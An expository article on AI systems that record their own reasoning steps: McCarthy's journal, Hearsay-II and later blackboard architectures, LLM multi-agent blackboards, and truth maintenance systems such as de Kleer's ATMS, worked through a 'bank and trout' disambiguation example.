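# Recording every reasoning step of a knowledge-based language system in its own knowledge base

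## What it means for a language system to record its own reasoning

A knowledge-based language system is a program that interprets text using a knowledge base. The knowledge base stores explicit facts and rules in a formal language, and the program can draw conclusions from them. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s. The facts can be simple, such as "trout live in water", but a program needs a great many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) singles out Roger Schank's group for recognising how heavily language understanding depends on background knowledge, including "scripts", which are stored outlines of how familiar events, such as a restaurant meal, usually unfold.

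Some of these systems also store the meanings they considered for a text, what followed from each, and which ones they dropped and why. A person, or the program itself, can then examine how the system reached an answer and correct the step that went wrong.

### From a sentence to formal statements

Take the sentence "Ann waited at the bank". The program first parses it, which means grouping the words by the rules of a grammar: "Ann" is a noun phrase, "waited at the bank" is a verb phrase, and the two together make a sentence. A word list supplies the details the grammar needs, for example that "waited" is a past-tense verb. A second step turns the grouped words into logic:

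`Waiting(e1), Agent(e1, Ann), Place(e1, b1)`

Here `e1` names an event, `b1` names a place, and the three statements together mean that Ann waited at that place. This kind of logic has been the usual choice since the field's early years. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy proposed a program that would take a list of premises in a formal language, probably a part of predicate calculus, and draw immediate conclusions from them.

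Grammar does not determine what kind of place `b1` is, because English has one word where the logic needs two symbols. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) gives the machine two words, lock1 and lock2, for the "lock" on a door and the "lock" of hair. For closely related senses, McCarthy suspected that one symbol might be enough, as with a bank as an institution and as a building, because there are too many such pairs to separate them all. The possible readings of a text multiply with the number of senses the word list gives each word. Two words with two senses each give four readings, and ten such words give 1,024, which is one reason full records grow so large.

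A reading, or interpretation, of a text is one candidate meaning written in the formal language. An entailment of a reading is a statement that must be true if the reading and the background knowledge are true.

### The bank and the trout

Consider a program that works through this text one sentence at a time:

*Ann waited at the bank. Her line was not moving. Then a trout took the bait.*

In English, its records might run as follows.

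1. Senses of "bank": bank1, the premises of a financial institution; bank2, the side of a river.
2. Senses of "line": line1, a queue of people; line2, a fishing line.
3. Candidate A: bank1 with line1. It entails that Ann is indoors, in a queue of customers.
4. Candidate B: bank2 with line2. It entails that Ann is fishing and that her line hangs in a river.
5. Candidates C and D. C (bank1 with line2) entails that Ann is fishing inside a financial bank. Those buildings contain no fishing water, so C fails. D (bank2 with line1) entails a queue on a riverside. Nothing contradicts D, but the text mentions nothing to queue for, so D gets a low rank.
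6. First choice: A, because queueing is a usual thing to do in a financial bank. B and D stay in the store.
7. Clash: the third sentence has a trout taking bait. If all three sentences describe one scene, A entails a live trout in a financial bank. Trout live in water, and the building has none. A fails.
8. Return to B, from record 4. Trout live in rivers and bait hangs on fishing lines, so the third sentence fits. D survives too, but under D the bait has no owner. New choice: B.

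The return at record 8 takes little work because the riverside reading is still in the store. Older systems often had no such store. Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action and Introspection*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, criticises the AI programming language PLANNER for keeping no explanatory information beyond its control stack, the list of procedures still in progress. After a failure, the stack identified only the procedure that ran last as a possible cause. On the trout text, such a program would first undo its latest choice, the sense of "line". It would try a reading in which Ann fishes in the lobby of a financial bank before it reconsidered the sense of "bank".

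Record 7 also depends on the unstated assumption that the three sentences describe a single scene. If a fourth sentence reads "Her brother sent her a photo of it from the river," the trout is somewhere else, the clash disappears, and Ann may be standing in a queue after all. A program that recorded why it rejected reading A can find the assumption that failed and restore A, while one that only deleted A would have to start again.

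### Why a record of a reading must not assert it

Suppose records 3 and 4 had added "Ann is in a financial bank" and "Ann is on a riverside" to the knowledge base as facts. Given the rule that a person is in one place at a time, the knowledge base would contradict itself. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could then prove any false statement.

The record therefore has to mention the reading without endorsing it. One way is to give the reading a name and state facts about the name, as in `Considered(A, step3)`. What holds inside the reading then needs a wrapper. McCarthy's 2004 notes use the form `Ist(c, p)`, which means that statement *p* holds in context *c*; McCarthy's own example places a man's intention to eat dinner at home inside the context of that man's awareness. For the trout text, the program would store

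`Ist(A, InQueue(Ann))`

and could reason as freely as it liked within A. Outside A, all it has is the fact that Ann is in a queue according to A. That fact is still true after A fails, and so is the fact that the program considered A at step 3. The history never needs retracting, however wrong the readings in it turn out to be.

Doyle's thesis draws a related distinction between potential and actual beliefs. The program stores each potential belief with the reasons for it. The belief counts as actual only while at least one of those reasons leads back to the program's current beliefs.

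### Five things a system may record

The eight records above mix several kinds of information, and real systems differ a good deal in which kinds they keep.

| Kind of record | What it holds | In the trout text |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Statements the program accepts | Ann is fishing |
| Justifications | The facts, rules and earlier conclusions on which a conclusion rests | Trout live in rivers; bait hangs on fishing lines; the sentences describe one scene |
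| Rejected alternatives | Readings the program dropped, each with the reason | The queue in a financial bank, dropped because of the trout |
| Entailments tested | What the program derived from a reading in order to check it | "A live trout is in a financial bank" |
| Control decisions | Which step the program took next, and on what grounds | The queue reading first, because people usually queue in banks |

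Control decisions are the easiest of these to leave out, since a program can run without any description of them. Much of Doyle's first chapter is about the problems this omission causes. In PLANNER, facts about the world were PLANNER assertions, but anyone who wanted to refer to the control stack had to do so in LISP, the underlying language. A PLANNER program therefore could not reason about why it had taken one step and skipped another. Doyle's example is a simulated robot that trips over a pot of gold on its way to rob a bank and proceeds to the robbery anyway, because nothing in its memory connected the robbery with the purpose of getting money. McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, similarly argues that a stack of subgoals is not enough unless it is "observable and not merely obeyable".

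A trace, a justification and an explanation are different accounts of reasoning. A trace is the time-ordered record of the steps a system took, including those that led nowhere, so the trace of the trout text is all eight records. The justification of "Ann is fishing" is much shorter. It contains the riverside reading, the third sentence, the facts about trout and bait, and the one-scene assumption, but omits the detour through the queue reading. An explanation is an account for a particular reader. "The trout shows that 'line' means a fishing line" would satisfy most people, though it omits the one-scene assumption, on which the conclusion depends. An explanation may use only part of the trace, and it may also differ from what the trace records.

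The research literature does not distinguish between these words. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews about three dozen programs that model a mind and store records of their own processing. Of the 35 systems whose vocabulary it tabulates, 21 use the word "trace", for things as different as chains of inference and logs of program execution. Nolte and colleagues point out that the word may be this common partly because it was one of their search terms.

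### Keeping the record in the language of the knowledge

A program could write its eight records to a text file in ordinary English, as most software does with its logs, and people could read them. Nolte and colleagues note that tools can turn such logs into events a machine can process, but that the analysis usually happens outside the system, which keeps running as before.

If the records are in the same formal language as the facts about trout, the inference procedure that answers questions about trout can also answer questions about the records. For example, a user can get a list of the readings the program rejected because of the one-scene assumption. The program can also search the records for patterns in its own reasoning. In his 2004 notes, McCarthy wishes that SNARK, a theorem-proving program by Mark Stickel, would observe that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas.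 He also sketches a remedy in which one program monitors another's intermediate results, finds too many of them redundant, and restarts it with a ban on sentences of a certain form. Similarly, a language system could detect that in fishing magazines it nearly always tries the financial sense of "bank" first and then has to reject it, and change the order in which it tries the senses.

The program corrects its reasoning by the same means. Doyle's design treats every inference as an action and records it as a reason. The program can defeat any reason by recording, as a further reason, that the inference did not apply in this case. The brother's photo from the river would supply such a reason, defeating the rejection of the queue reading without anyone having to edit the program.

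Recording every reasoning step required more processor time and memory than the machines of 1980 could provide. Doyle reports that programs of this general kind, on "absolutely trivial" problems and with no wasted searches, ran for a quarter of an hour of processor time and exhausted the available memory. Doyle expected to need machines a thousand times larger, and the thesis is mostly a design.

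### Three ways to judge a system

A second program could also reach the correct riverside reading of the trout text, but for a bad reason. It could use one crude rule that chooses the riverside sense of "bank" whenever a text mentions an animal.

One way to judge this program is to treat it as a black box, a system whose internal steps are unavailable or unreadable, and compare its outputs with the correct ones. The program passes on the trout text, and a tester would find the bad rule only by happening to include something like "Ann waited at the bank. Outside, a dog barked." Still, testing works on any system, and it measures how often the answers are right, which reading traces cannot do.

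Another way is to ask for an explanation after the fact. A separate routine takes the text and the answer and composes a reason that connects them, perhaps "trout live in rivers". That reason is true, and most readers would accept it, but the program did not use it to reach the answer. The explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasoning does not match the process that produced the output. It can still serve as a hypothesis, which a tester can check by replacing the trout with a dog. If the trout mattered, the answer should change.

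A reader can find the animal rule the first time they check the recorded path. They can also find a false fact in the knowledge base that did no harm on this occasion, but only if they know enough to recognise it as false, because the record shows premises without verifying them. Steps that the program doesn't record stay invisible. Worse, the code that writes the record may be separate from the code that makes the choice, so the record can stop matching how the program chooses. Doyle's design guards against this because the program uses its current set of recorded reasons to determine what it currently believes. A wrong entry would therefore change the program's beliefs as well as the account of them.

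Doyle complained that most AI publications of the time offered either a black-box algorithm for some problem or a formal language for some subject area. His worry was partly social, because computer files with false information were already ruining people's credit ratings and employment records. He argued that if programs kept a history of their inputs and computations, people could trace an error to bad input, a faulty program or another database that had passed it on.

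### McCarthy's journal

John McCarthy of Stanford University gave an early general statement of the idea. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy asks what a robot would have to represent about its own mind to carry out the tasks people give it, and offers fragments of a logical language for the purpose. His book review *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995) lists the main requirements. One is that the robot keep "a journal of physical and intellectual events", so that it can refer back to its past beliefs, observations and actions. Another is that it observe how it arrived at its current beliefs. McCarthy expected most of the important beliefs to come from nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

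In the terms used above, the journal is a trace. McCarthy calls a justification a "pedigree" and says each belief should have one, so that the robot can revise the belief when the beliefs it was derived from change. The 1997 paper notes that reason maintenance systems, programs that track which beliefs support which, already kept pedigrees, but not as sentences they could use in reasoning.

McCarthy also wanted the robot to answer the question "Why don't I believe p?" This is difficult because showing that a statement does not follow from a theory implies that the theory is consistent, since everything follows from an inconsistent one, and Gödel proved that a sufficiently rich theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore proposed proving only that, if the theory is consistent, the statement does not follow from it. A journal makes the question much easier in one common case,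 when the program held a belief and later gave it up. For example, the answer to "Why don't I believe that Ann is in a queue?" is in record 7, where the program dropped that reading and noted the trout. The journal does not help with statements that the program never considered.

Parts of the idea existed before 1995. Doyle had designed a program in 1980 that described its own inferences in its own language, and Nolte and colleagues point to PRODIGY, a problem-solving system from 1991 that stored traces of its work. They credit McCarthy with the explicit claim that a robot needs such a journal for introspective consciousness. McCarthy concedes in his abstract that programs with the kind of consciousness he describes "do not yet exist", although some had components of it.

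Many systems have since kept something like a journal. According to Nolte and colleagues, their designers often borrowed from human psychology and reinvented what earlier programs had done. There is less evidence that keeping a journal helps. For at least half of the systems in their review, Nolte and colleagues could extract no evaluation data from the published reports. The systems also differ in what they record. Soar, a long-running model of human cognition, stores its episodes automatically, whereas Metacat, a program that solves analogy puzzles, selects the events significant enough to keep.

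## Hearsay-II: competing interpretations kept on a shared blackboard

The trout text starts from known words, but a program that listens to speech must first work out the words from a noisy signal. Uncertainty about one sound makes the words and phrases containing it uncertain too. If the program cannot distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", it has four candidates for a three-word phrase: "till Bob rings", "till Bob brings", "tell Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings".

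In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues use this example to explain why their system kept many partial interpretations at once. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, in a speech-understanding programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 1971 to 1976. Work on Hearsay-II, the successor to an earlier Hearsay, began in 1973. Users asked it spoken questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers, for example "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?" Its modules communicated through a blackboard, a shared working memory where each posted partial results and read those of the others.

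### Hypotheses, links and the scheduler

The blackboard had a level for each kind of description, from acoustic measurements at the bottom through segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases to the database query at the top. Each entry was a hypothesis, a partial interpretation that some module had constructed. It carried a label (such as the word FLYING or the syllable ING), its start and end times within the utterance, and a credibility rating. Erman and Lesser (1975), in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, gave hypotheses at every level the same fixed set of attributes, so a module could use an entry without knowing which other module had written it.

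Explicit links connected each hypothesis to the ones that had suggested it. A phrase was linked to its words, the words to syllables, and the syllables to segments of sound, so following the links down from an accepted sentence would give most of its justification. The blackboard could hold incompatible interpretations of the same stretch of sound because it stored them only as rated guesses. Erman and Lesser wanted the links partly so that the system could recover from an error by going back to one particular choice without redoing the rest.

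The modules, called knowledge sources, each had a condition and an action. The September 1976 version had thirteen. One, MOW, looked up syllables in a pronunciation dictionary and proposed words. PREDICT listed the words the grammar allowed next to a phrase, and VERIFY compared those words with the sound.

Knowledge sources responded to changes on the blackboard rather than calling each other. When one of them changed the blackboard, a monitor program queued the condition programs registered for that kind of change. If a condition program's condition was met, it queued an action, with a note of the hypotheses that had triggered the action and the changes it would probably make. The scheduler used these notes and the state of the best hypotheses so far to calculate a priority for each queued item. It then ran the item with the highest priority, and the cycle repeated.

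### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Erman and colleagues describe in 39 steps how Hearsay-II recognized this question, which lasted 2.25 seconds. Their account simplifies a few details of the actual run and omits actions that the scheduler never chose.

By step 5 the blackboard held 90 word hypotheses. Four were correct: ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN. ANY and FEIGENBAUM were missing. At step 6 the system picked four starting points for building longer phrases, two of them wrong. These are the phrases that mattered most, with ratings out of 100:

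| Step | Phrase | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ARE | 97 | Grew into both ARE REDDY and ARE ANY |
| 8 | AND FELDMAN | 90 | Grew leftwards |
| 9 | EIGHT | 85 | Failed to grow; the system rejected it at step 15 |
| 10 | SHAW AND MARVIN | 75 | The scheduler never returned to it |
| 12 | ARE REDDY | 91 | Led for a time, then lost |
| 13 | ARE ANY | 86 | Became part of the answer at step 25 |
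| 16 | FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | 85 | Grew leftwards |
| 18 | BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | 84 | Became part of the answer at step 25 |
| 19 | ABOUT FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | 83 | Only WHAT could precede it, and WHAT scored 10 |
| 25 | ARE ANY BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | 85 | The system accepted it at step 38 |

The system went wrong at step 11. The grammar allowed 292 words after ARE, and VERIFY rejected 277 of them because they did not match the sound. Among the other 15, REDDY (the surname of one of the system's designers) scored 85 and the correct word, ANY, scored only 65, and both stayed on the blackboard.

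The scheduler did not extend either phrase immediately. It took length into account as well as rating, and ranked FEIGENBAUM, rated 80, above REDDY, rated 85, because FEIGENBAUM covered much more of the utterance. The search therefore moved to the end of the sentence and worked backwards. At step 23, PREDICT listed the words that could precede BY. One of them was ANY, which had been on the blackboard since step 11. Two steps later, the module that joined words to phrases attached ANY, found that it was also the last word of ARE ANY, and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence.

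The sentence scored 85, less than the 91 of ARE REDDY. The method did not guarantee that the first complete sentence would be the best. The system deactivated several dozen hypotheses that were unlikely to beat it and worked on the others for eleven more steps, including "are Reddy cited by" and "are you regularly". No extension of ARE REDDY scored above 80. The system then accepted the correct sentence and translated it into a database instruction to narrow the current list to works by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

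### Accuracy and speed

At the end of 1976, Hearsay-II produced the wrong database query for 9 percent of its test sentences and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. Its vocabulary was 1,011 words. The test had only 23 new sentences, averaging seven words each, so 9 percent is about two sentences. All came from one speaker, who used a close-talking microphone in a computer terminal room and had supplied 20 to 30 sentences for tuning. The program needed about 60 million machine instructions for each second of speech. Its first complete version, in January 1976, had a 250-word vocabulary and got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong.

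DARPA had asked for under 10 percent error on a 1,000-word vocabulary with many speakers. Only HARPY, also from Carnegie Mellon, clearly met these goals, and it was more accurate and faster than Hearsay-II on the same tasks and test data. HARPY used the same modules as Hearsay-II to measure the sound and cut it into segments, but it had no separate modules for words and grammar. Instead, a compiler took 13 hours to merge grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation into one network of 15,000 nodes. A simple search then looked for the path through the network that best matched the segments.

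This comparison suggests that an open, inspectable workspace hurts performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Erman and colleagues also attribute HARPY's lead to better rules for the boundaries between words and to much more debugging. They found more direct evidence within Hearsay-II, where most knowledge sources kept their intermediate results in private data structures. Attempts to move that work onto the blackboard either failed completely or made the system intolerably slow.

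### What the blackboard left out

Because modules kept private structures, the blackboard recorded the results of their work but little of the work itself. MOW, for instance, generated about 50 candidate words for each syllable position, posted some, and stored the rest privately. The 277 words that VERIFY rejected at step 11 were partly recorded. PREDICT attached its whole list to the phrase ARE, and VERIFY attached the words that had passed, so a reader could identify the rejected words by comparing the two lists. But the comparisons with the sound that ruled those words out took place inside VERIFY.

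The larger omission was control, or how the system chose its next action. Waiting actions sat in queues outside the blackboard, and the scheduler's code turned ratings, lengths and other measures into priorities. The blackboard held the rating of ARE REDDY, for example, but not the calculation that put other phrases ahead of it and made it wait until step 27. As a partial exception, two knowledge sources steered the search by posting goals on the blackboard, such as how many words MOW should propose in each stretch of the utterance.

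The reasoning missing from the blackboard had a large effect on the results. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the scheduler with a version that ran every triggered action in no particular order. The word-for-word error rate rose from 29 to 48 percent, and processing time more than doubled. These figures come from a different configuration than the final test. A record of the hypotheses alone therefore leaves out much of why the system succeeded or failed on a given sentence.

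### Hearsay-III and BB1: putting control on a blackboard

Nii's history of the design, *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, shows that many systems copied the organisation of Hearsay-II. Two of these systems dealt directly with the missing control decisions.

The first came from the University of Southern California in 1980. In *HEARSAY-III*, Balzer, Erman and colleagues argued that scheduling is complex enough to need its own blackboard. Their framework recorded every triggered action as an entry on a second blackboard, used for scheduling. Special knowledge sources could read these entries, assign them priorities and post further notes, such as pointers to the best current hypotheses. The scheduler itself could then be a simple loop that took the first item from a queue.

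Hearsay-III also represented an undecided choice as an object, called a "choice set", which listed the alternative interpretations and stood in for the one the system had yet to select. One application, SAFE, turned informal English descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Given "Send an acknowledgment to the imp and pass the message on to the host", SAFE had to decide whether the two actions happened in sequence or in parallel with steps it already knew about. It could build the larger structure around the choice set and decide later.

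Where the alternatives belonged in different places, the system pursued each in its own context, a separate version of the blackboard's contents. A context that broke a constraint became "poisoned", and only knowledge sources designed to diagnose and repair the problem could run there. (The next section covers the more general problem of withdrawing a conclusion when its support fails.) When Balzer and colleagues published, they had tested Hearsay-III only on two small puzzles, and SAFE was still being rebuilt on it.

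Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1, developed at Stanford in the 1980s, went further by storing a plan for the system's own behaviour. Its control blackboard held strategies, narrower "focus" decisions about which kinds of action to prefer, and the cycles during which each applied. The scheduler rated every pending action against that plan. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes how PROTEAN, a program that models protein shapes and does not process language, uses such a plan.

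On cycle 27, PROTEAN's highest-rated action, with a priority of 196, was to fit two helices to each other. It could not run because one helix had no fixed position relative to the rest of the model, so the scheduler ran an action with a priority of 92 instead. Over the next two cycles, control knowledge sources posted two new focus decisions. One, F8, favoured any action that would anchor the loose helix. The scheduler chose such an action on cycle 30, and BB1 deactivated F8 on cycle 31 because it had served its purpose. The original action ran on cycle 34.

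Hearsay-II had no comparable entry for the purpose behind a step. BB1's stored plan contains the answer to "Why did you anchor that helix on cycle 30?" F8 was in force, and the system had posted it because a more valuable action was blocked. *Application of the BB1 blackboard control architecture to arrangement-assembly tasks* (Hayes-Roth, Johnson and colleagues, 1986) lists the ability to explain its actions in terms of its strategy and to learn new strategy from experience among BB1's capabilities. Such an explanation can still be selective. One that named only F8 would leave out the other four focus decisions in force on cycle 30, which the scheduler also used to rate the actions.

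### Language-model agents around a blackboard

The blackboard design has returned in systems built from language-model agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running code or searching the web, and reads the result. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) lists the blackboard among the ways such agents communicate. It warns that a shared store can become a bottleneck and can spread false or malicious information to every agent that reads it. *ARIADNE* (May 2026) describes a system that writes programs for coding competitions and combines a blackboard with tree search.

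Some of these systems stay fairly close to Hearsay-II. In Han and Zhang's *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the agents have no memory modules of their own and communicate only through the blackboard. A critic agent points out errors in the posted messages, and another agent looks for contradictions between them. But a language model chooses which agent acts next, based on the question, the messages and a description of each agent's abilities. As in Hearsay-II, control depends on a calculation inside the scheduler, but here even reading the scheduler's code would not reveal it.

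*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison. The task was to answer questions from a large, disorderly collection of data files without being told which files mattered. A language model first grouped the files by name, and each group got its own agent, which studied the files in advance. Another agent searched the web. A main agent, limited to ten actions, posted requests for data on the blackboard, and each of the other agents decided for itself whether it could help.

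In the closest baseline, the main agent had the same helpers but had to address them by name and assign them tasks. The table gives the average percentage score over three benchmarks:

| Language model | Assigned tasks | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.03 | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.49 | 16.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.01 | 28.53 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.63 | 31.43 |

Much stronger models exist now, so the differences between the columns matter more than the scores themselves. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard version was also better at finding the right files, with an F1 score (which combines how many of the right files it found with how few wrong ones it included) of 0.561 against 0.513. Salemi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the helpers' freedom to volunteer. That is plausible, but a broadcast request also puts every helper to work, and on a sample of 50 questions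 the blackboard version cost 1.8 times as much per question. Without a baseline with the same budget, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the blackboard and how much from the extra computation.

Salemi and colleagues used the blackboard for coordination. Their measurements cover answers, files found, running time and cost, and they examine posted requests only in case studies. In one of these, three of eight helpers replied to a request and together identified every file the question needed. The replies went to a second board that only the main agent could read, so that the helpers would not influence one another. Hearsay-II relied on that kind of influence. It kept the word ANY despite its low score because a module working from the other end of the sentence found it on the blackboard. In the 2025 system, only the main agent compares the replies, and it may ignore any of them.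 Its reasoning is recorded in its own prompt history, not on either board.

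## Truth maintenance: recording the support for each belief and the combinations that failed

When a program gives up a statement, it should also give up whatever it concluded from that statement, unless those conclusions have other support. Users of Hearsay-III had to write modules to do this for each application. Truth maintenance systems, which McCarthy mentioned as "reason maintenance systems", are general-purpose components that do this work.

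### The reasoner and the record-keeper

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a program with two parts, a reasoner and a truth maintenance system (TMS). The reasoner holds all the knowledge of the subject, draws the inferences, and passes each one to the TMS as a justification. The TMS works out which statements have support, given all the justifications so far, and the reasoner consults the result before its next step.

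The truth maintenance system treats each statement as a symbol with no internal structure. To conclude "this fish lives in water", the reasoner has to match the rule "all trout live in water" against "this fish is a trout". The truth maintenance system stores only a symbol for each of the three statements and a record that the conclusion follows from the other two. It can therefore work with any reasoner, but it cannot detect a bad inference.

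De Kleer uses a small puzzle to show how much work such records can save. The variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. The program uses the same formula to compute a very large number from each (a from x, b from y, c from z), and must find the settings in which a differs from b and b differs from c. Trying all eight settings from scratch takes 24 of these computations. Backtracking that always revises the latest choice first, as in PLANNER, takes 14.

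Eight of those 14 computations are still unnecessary. When x and y are both 0, a equals b whatever z is, so changing z cannot help. The program also erases a result each time it backs up over the choice that produced it, and later has to compute it again. A program that keeps each result with the choices behind it needs only six computations, one for each value of each variable.

### Doyle's system: beliefs that are in or out

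Doyle published a truth maintenance system in 1979, a year before the thesis described earlier. Every statement in it is either "in", meaning the program currently believes it, or "out", meaning it does not. A statement may be out simply because the program has no reason to believe it, so it need not be false.

A justification in this system has two lists. It is valid when every statement on the in-list is in and every statement on the out-list is out, and a statement needs one valid justification to be in. The out-list makes it possible to write defaults:

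- Conclusion: "line" means a queue
- In-list: the text contains the word "line"
- Out-list: "line" does not mean a queue

This makes the program read "line" as a queue unless it has a reason not to. Doyle calls a belief an assumption when its current support depends on something being out, as it does here.

Suppose the program reads the trout text with defaults of this kind. It assumes that the bank is a financial one, the line is a queue, and the three sentences describe one scene. It has also just guessed which of two women called Ann the text is about. Then it reads that the trout takes the bait. Bait needs a fishing line, but the scene has only a queue, so the reasoner reports a contradiction.

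Backtracking in strict order would try the other Ann, and the trout would produce the same contradiction. Doyle's system instead traces the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions beneath it, a method known as dependency-directed backtracking. Stallman and Sussman had introduced it in 1977 in a program that analysed electronic circuits. Here the system finds the queue and the single scene, but not Ann's identity, and picks one of the two assumptions it found as the culprit. If it picks the queue, it adds a justification for "'line' does not mean a queue", which rests on the word "line" and on the remaining assumption that there is one scene. The default then goes out, and the fishing sense replaces it.

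The program's interpretation now has Ann fishing in a financial bank, which is another contradiction. The same procedure withdraws the financial sense of "bank", and this withdrawal also rests on the one-scene assumption. If the text goes on to say that the trout was in a photo from Ann's brother, the one-scene assumption goes out, both withdrawals lose their support, and both defaults come back in. The program changes some marks but does not reinterpret the first two sentences.

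De Kleer had several complaints about this design. It holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so the program cannot compare the queue reading with the riverside reading. Resolving one contradiction often causes others, as it did here, and a statement may switch between in and out many times before the system settles. The program also has no good way to return to an earlier set of beliefs. The only direct way to change an assumption is to introduce a contradiction, which then stays in the records permanently.

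### De Kleer's system: assumptions, environments, labels and nogoods

De Kleer's own system can store contradictory beliefs together, and it records the assumptions each belief depends on. An assumption here is a decision to take something as true. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.

Each statement has a label listing the smallest consistent environments from which it follows. To find out whether a statement holds in some environment, the program checks whether that environment includes any environment in the label. It does not have to change marks when it moves from one reading to another.

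The system computes a label by combining the labels of the premises. In one of de Kleer's examples, with the assumptions renumbered 1 to 5, the program infers y = 0 from two equations:

- x + y = 1 holds under {1, 2} or {2, 3, 4}.
- x = 1 holds under {1, 3} or {4, 5}.
- {1, 2, 5} is a nogood.

Joining each set from the first label to each set from the second gives {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The system drops {1, 2, 4, 5} because it contains the nogood, and {1, 2, 3, 4} because {1, 2, 3} is already enough. The label of y = 0 is therefore {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4, 5}.

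### The trout text with stored nogoods

For the trout text, let A be the assumption that "bank" means a financial bank, B that it means a riverbank, Q that "line" means a queue, and F that it means a fishing line. (The letters now stand for single word senses. In the opening section they stood for whole readings.)

The reasoner reports four nogoods. {A, B} and {Q, F} each give one word two senses at once. {A, F} has Ann fishing in a financial bank. {B, Q} puts a queue on a riverbank, which we described in the opening section as unlikely but possible. De Kleer's basic system can't represent degrees of likelihood, so we assume here that the knowledge base rules it out.

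Four assumptions allow 16 environments. Any environment that contains a nogood is contradictory, so the four stored pairs eliminate nine of the 16. The two largest remaining environments are {A, Q} and {B, F}, and the reasoner can draw conclusions under each.

The trout then rules out the queue, assuming that the sentences describe one scene. If S stands for that assumption, the new nogood is {Q, S}. While the program holds S, the only complete reading is {B, F, S}.

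If the next sentence is "She looked at the scales", the last word could mean a fish's scales or a weighing machine. Three words with two senses each give eight combinations. Six of them contain a stored nogood, so the program can skip them without working out again why a queue on a riverbank is implausible. It only has to examine the two senses of "scales" under {B, F, S}.

If the trout turns out to be in a photo, S itself becomes a nogood. The table gives the labels of four conclusions before and after that correction.

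| Conclusion | Label after the trout | Label after the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is indoors | {A} | {A} |
| Ann is in a queue of customers | {A, Q} | {A, Q} |
| Ann's line hangs in a river | {B, F} | {B, F} |
| The trout took Ann's bait | {B, F, S} | None |

Only the conclusion that depended on S loses its support. {A, Q} and {B, F} are both available again, each with everything the program had concluded from it. The program needs another basis for choosing between them.

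This correction is easy because S was an assumption from the start. Removing an ordinary justification is much harder, since a contradiction may have depended on it. The system would then have to delete a nogood, restore any more specific nogoods that the deleted one had made redundant, and possibly revise every label. De Kleer advises attaching an extra assumption to any justification that might later prove wrong, and contradicting that assumption if it does, so someone has to guess in advance which facts may need correcting.

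### Up to 2^n environments

With n assumptions there are 2^n possible environments, because each assumption is either in the set or not. Twenty assumptions give more than a million. De Kleer still considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, although the number of possible environments then has 302 digits.

The system can be practical because it never lists all 2^n environments that n assumptions allow. It stores only the smallest sets of assumptions that support each statement and the smallest nogoods, and a single nogood of two assumptions eliminates a quarter of all environments. De Kleer argued that it is not easy to construct a problem that forces the system to consider all 2^n environments, unless the problem has that many solutions or takes that much work to set up.

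Five years later, DeCoste and Collins (1991) were less optimistic in *CATMS*. They report that labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex, because the system multiplies the labels of the premises. If a conclusion has ten premises and each premise holds under two alternative assumptions, the label can contain 1,024 environments, which is still far below the theoretical maximum.

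To remedy this, CATMS compresses the labels. In the paper's example, a conclusion follows from assumptions 7 and 8. Assumption 7 also follows from either {1, 2, 4} or {3, 4}, and assumption 8 from {5, 6}. De Kleer's system would store all six combinations of assumptions that support the conclusion, while CATMS stores only {7, 8}. When a user asks whether the conclusion holds under {3, 4, 5, 6}, CATMS works out that these assumptions imply 7 and 8, then checks the label. Each question takes some extra work, but the system has less to store and update.

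De Kleer's implementation also saves time and memory in more routine ways. It represents each environment as a string of bits, so the computer can compare two very quickly, and it handles nogoods of one or two assumptions separately. It discards assumptions that no longer make a difference, typically about 30 percent of them. A program can also save time and memory by exploring fewer environments. De Kleer recommends the system for tasks that call for all the solutions, and concedes that a program looking for just one must do extra work to limit the search.

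### What dependency records omit

The final labels are the same whatever order the assumptions and justifications arrive in. This is convenient for computing them, but the labels therefore don't show whether the program considered the queue or the fishing line first. Neither labels nor nogoods can record why the program tried one before the other.

Steps that produced nothing are missing too, because when the reasoner tries a rule that does not apply, there is no inference to report and so no justification to store. De Kleer points out that this causes trouble when the program moves to a different set of assumptions, where the rule might now succeed. Because it is hard to identify the rules that failed earlier, most reasoners of the time ran all the rules again. De Kleer's solution was a protocol under which the reasoner communicates every control decision to the truth maintenance system.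 He designed it to avoid doing any inference twice, not to produce a readable history.

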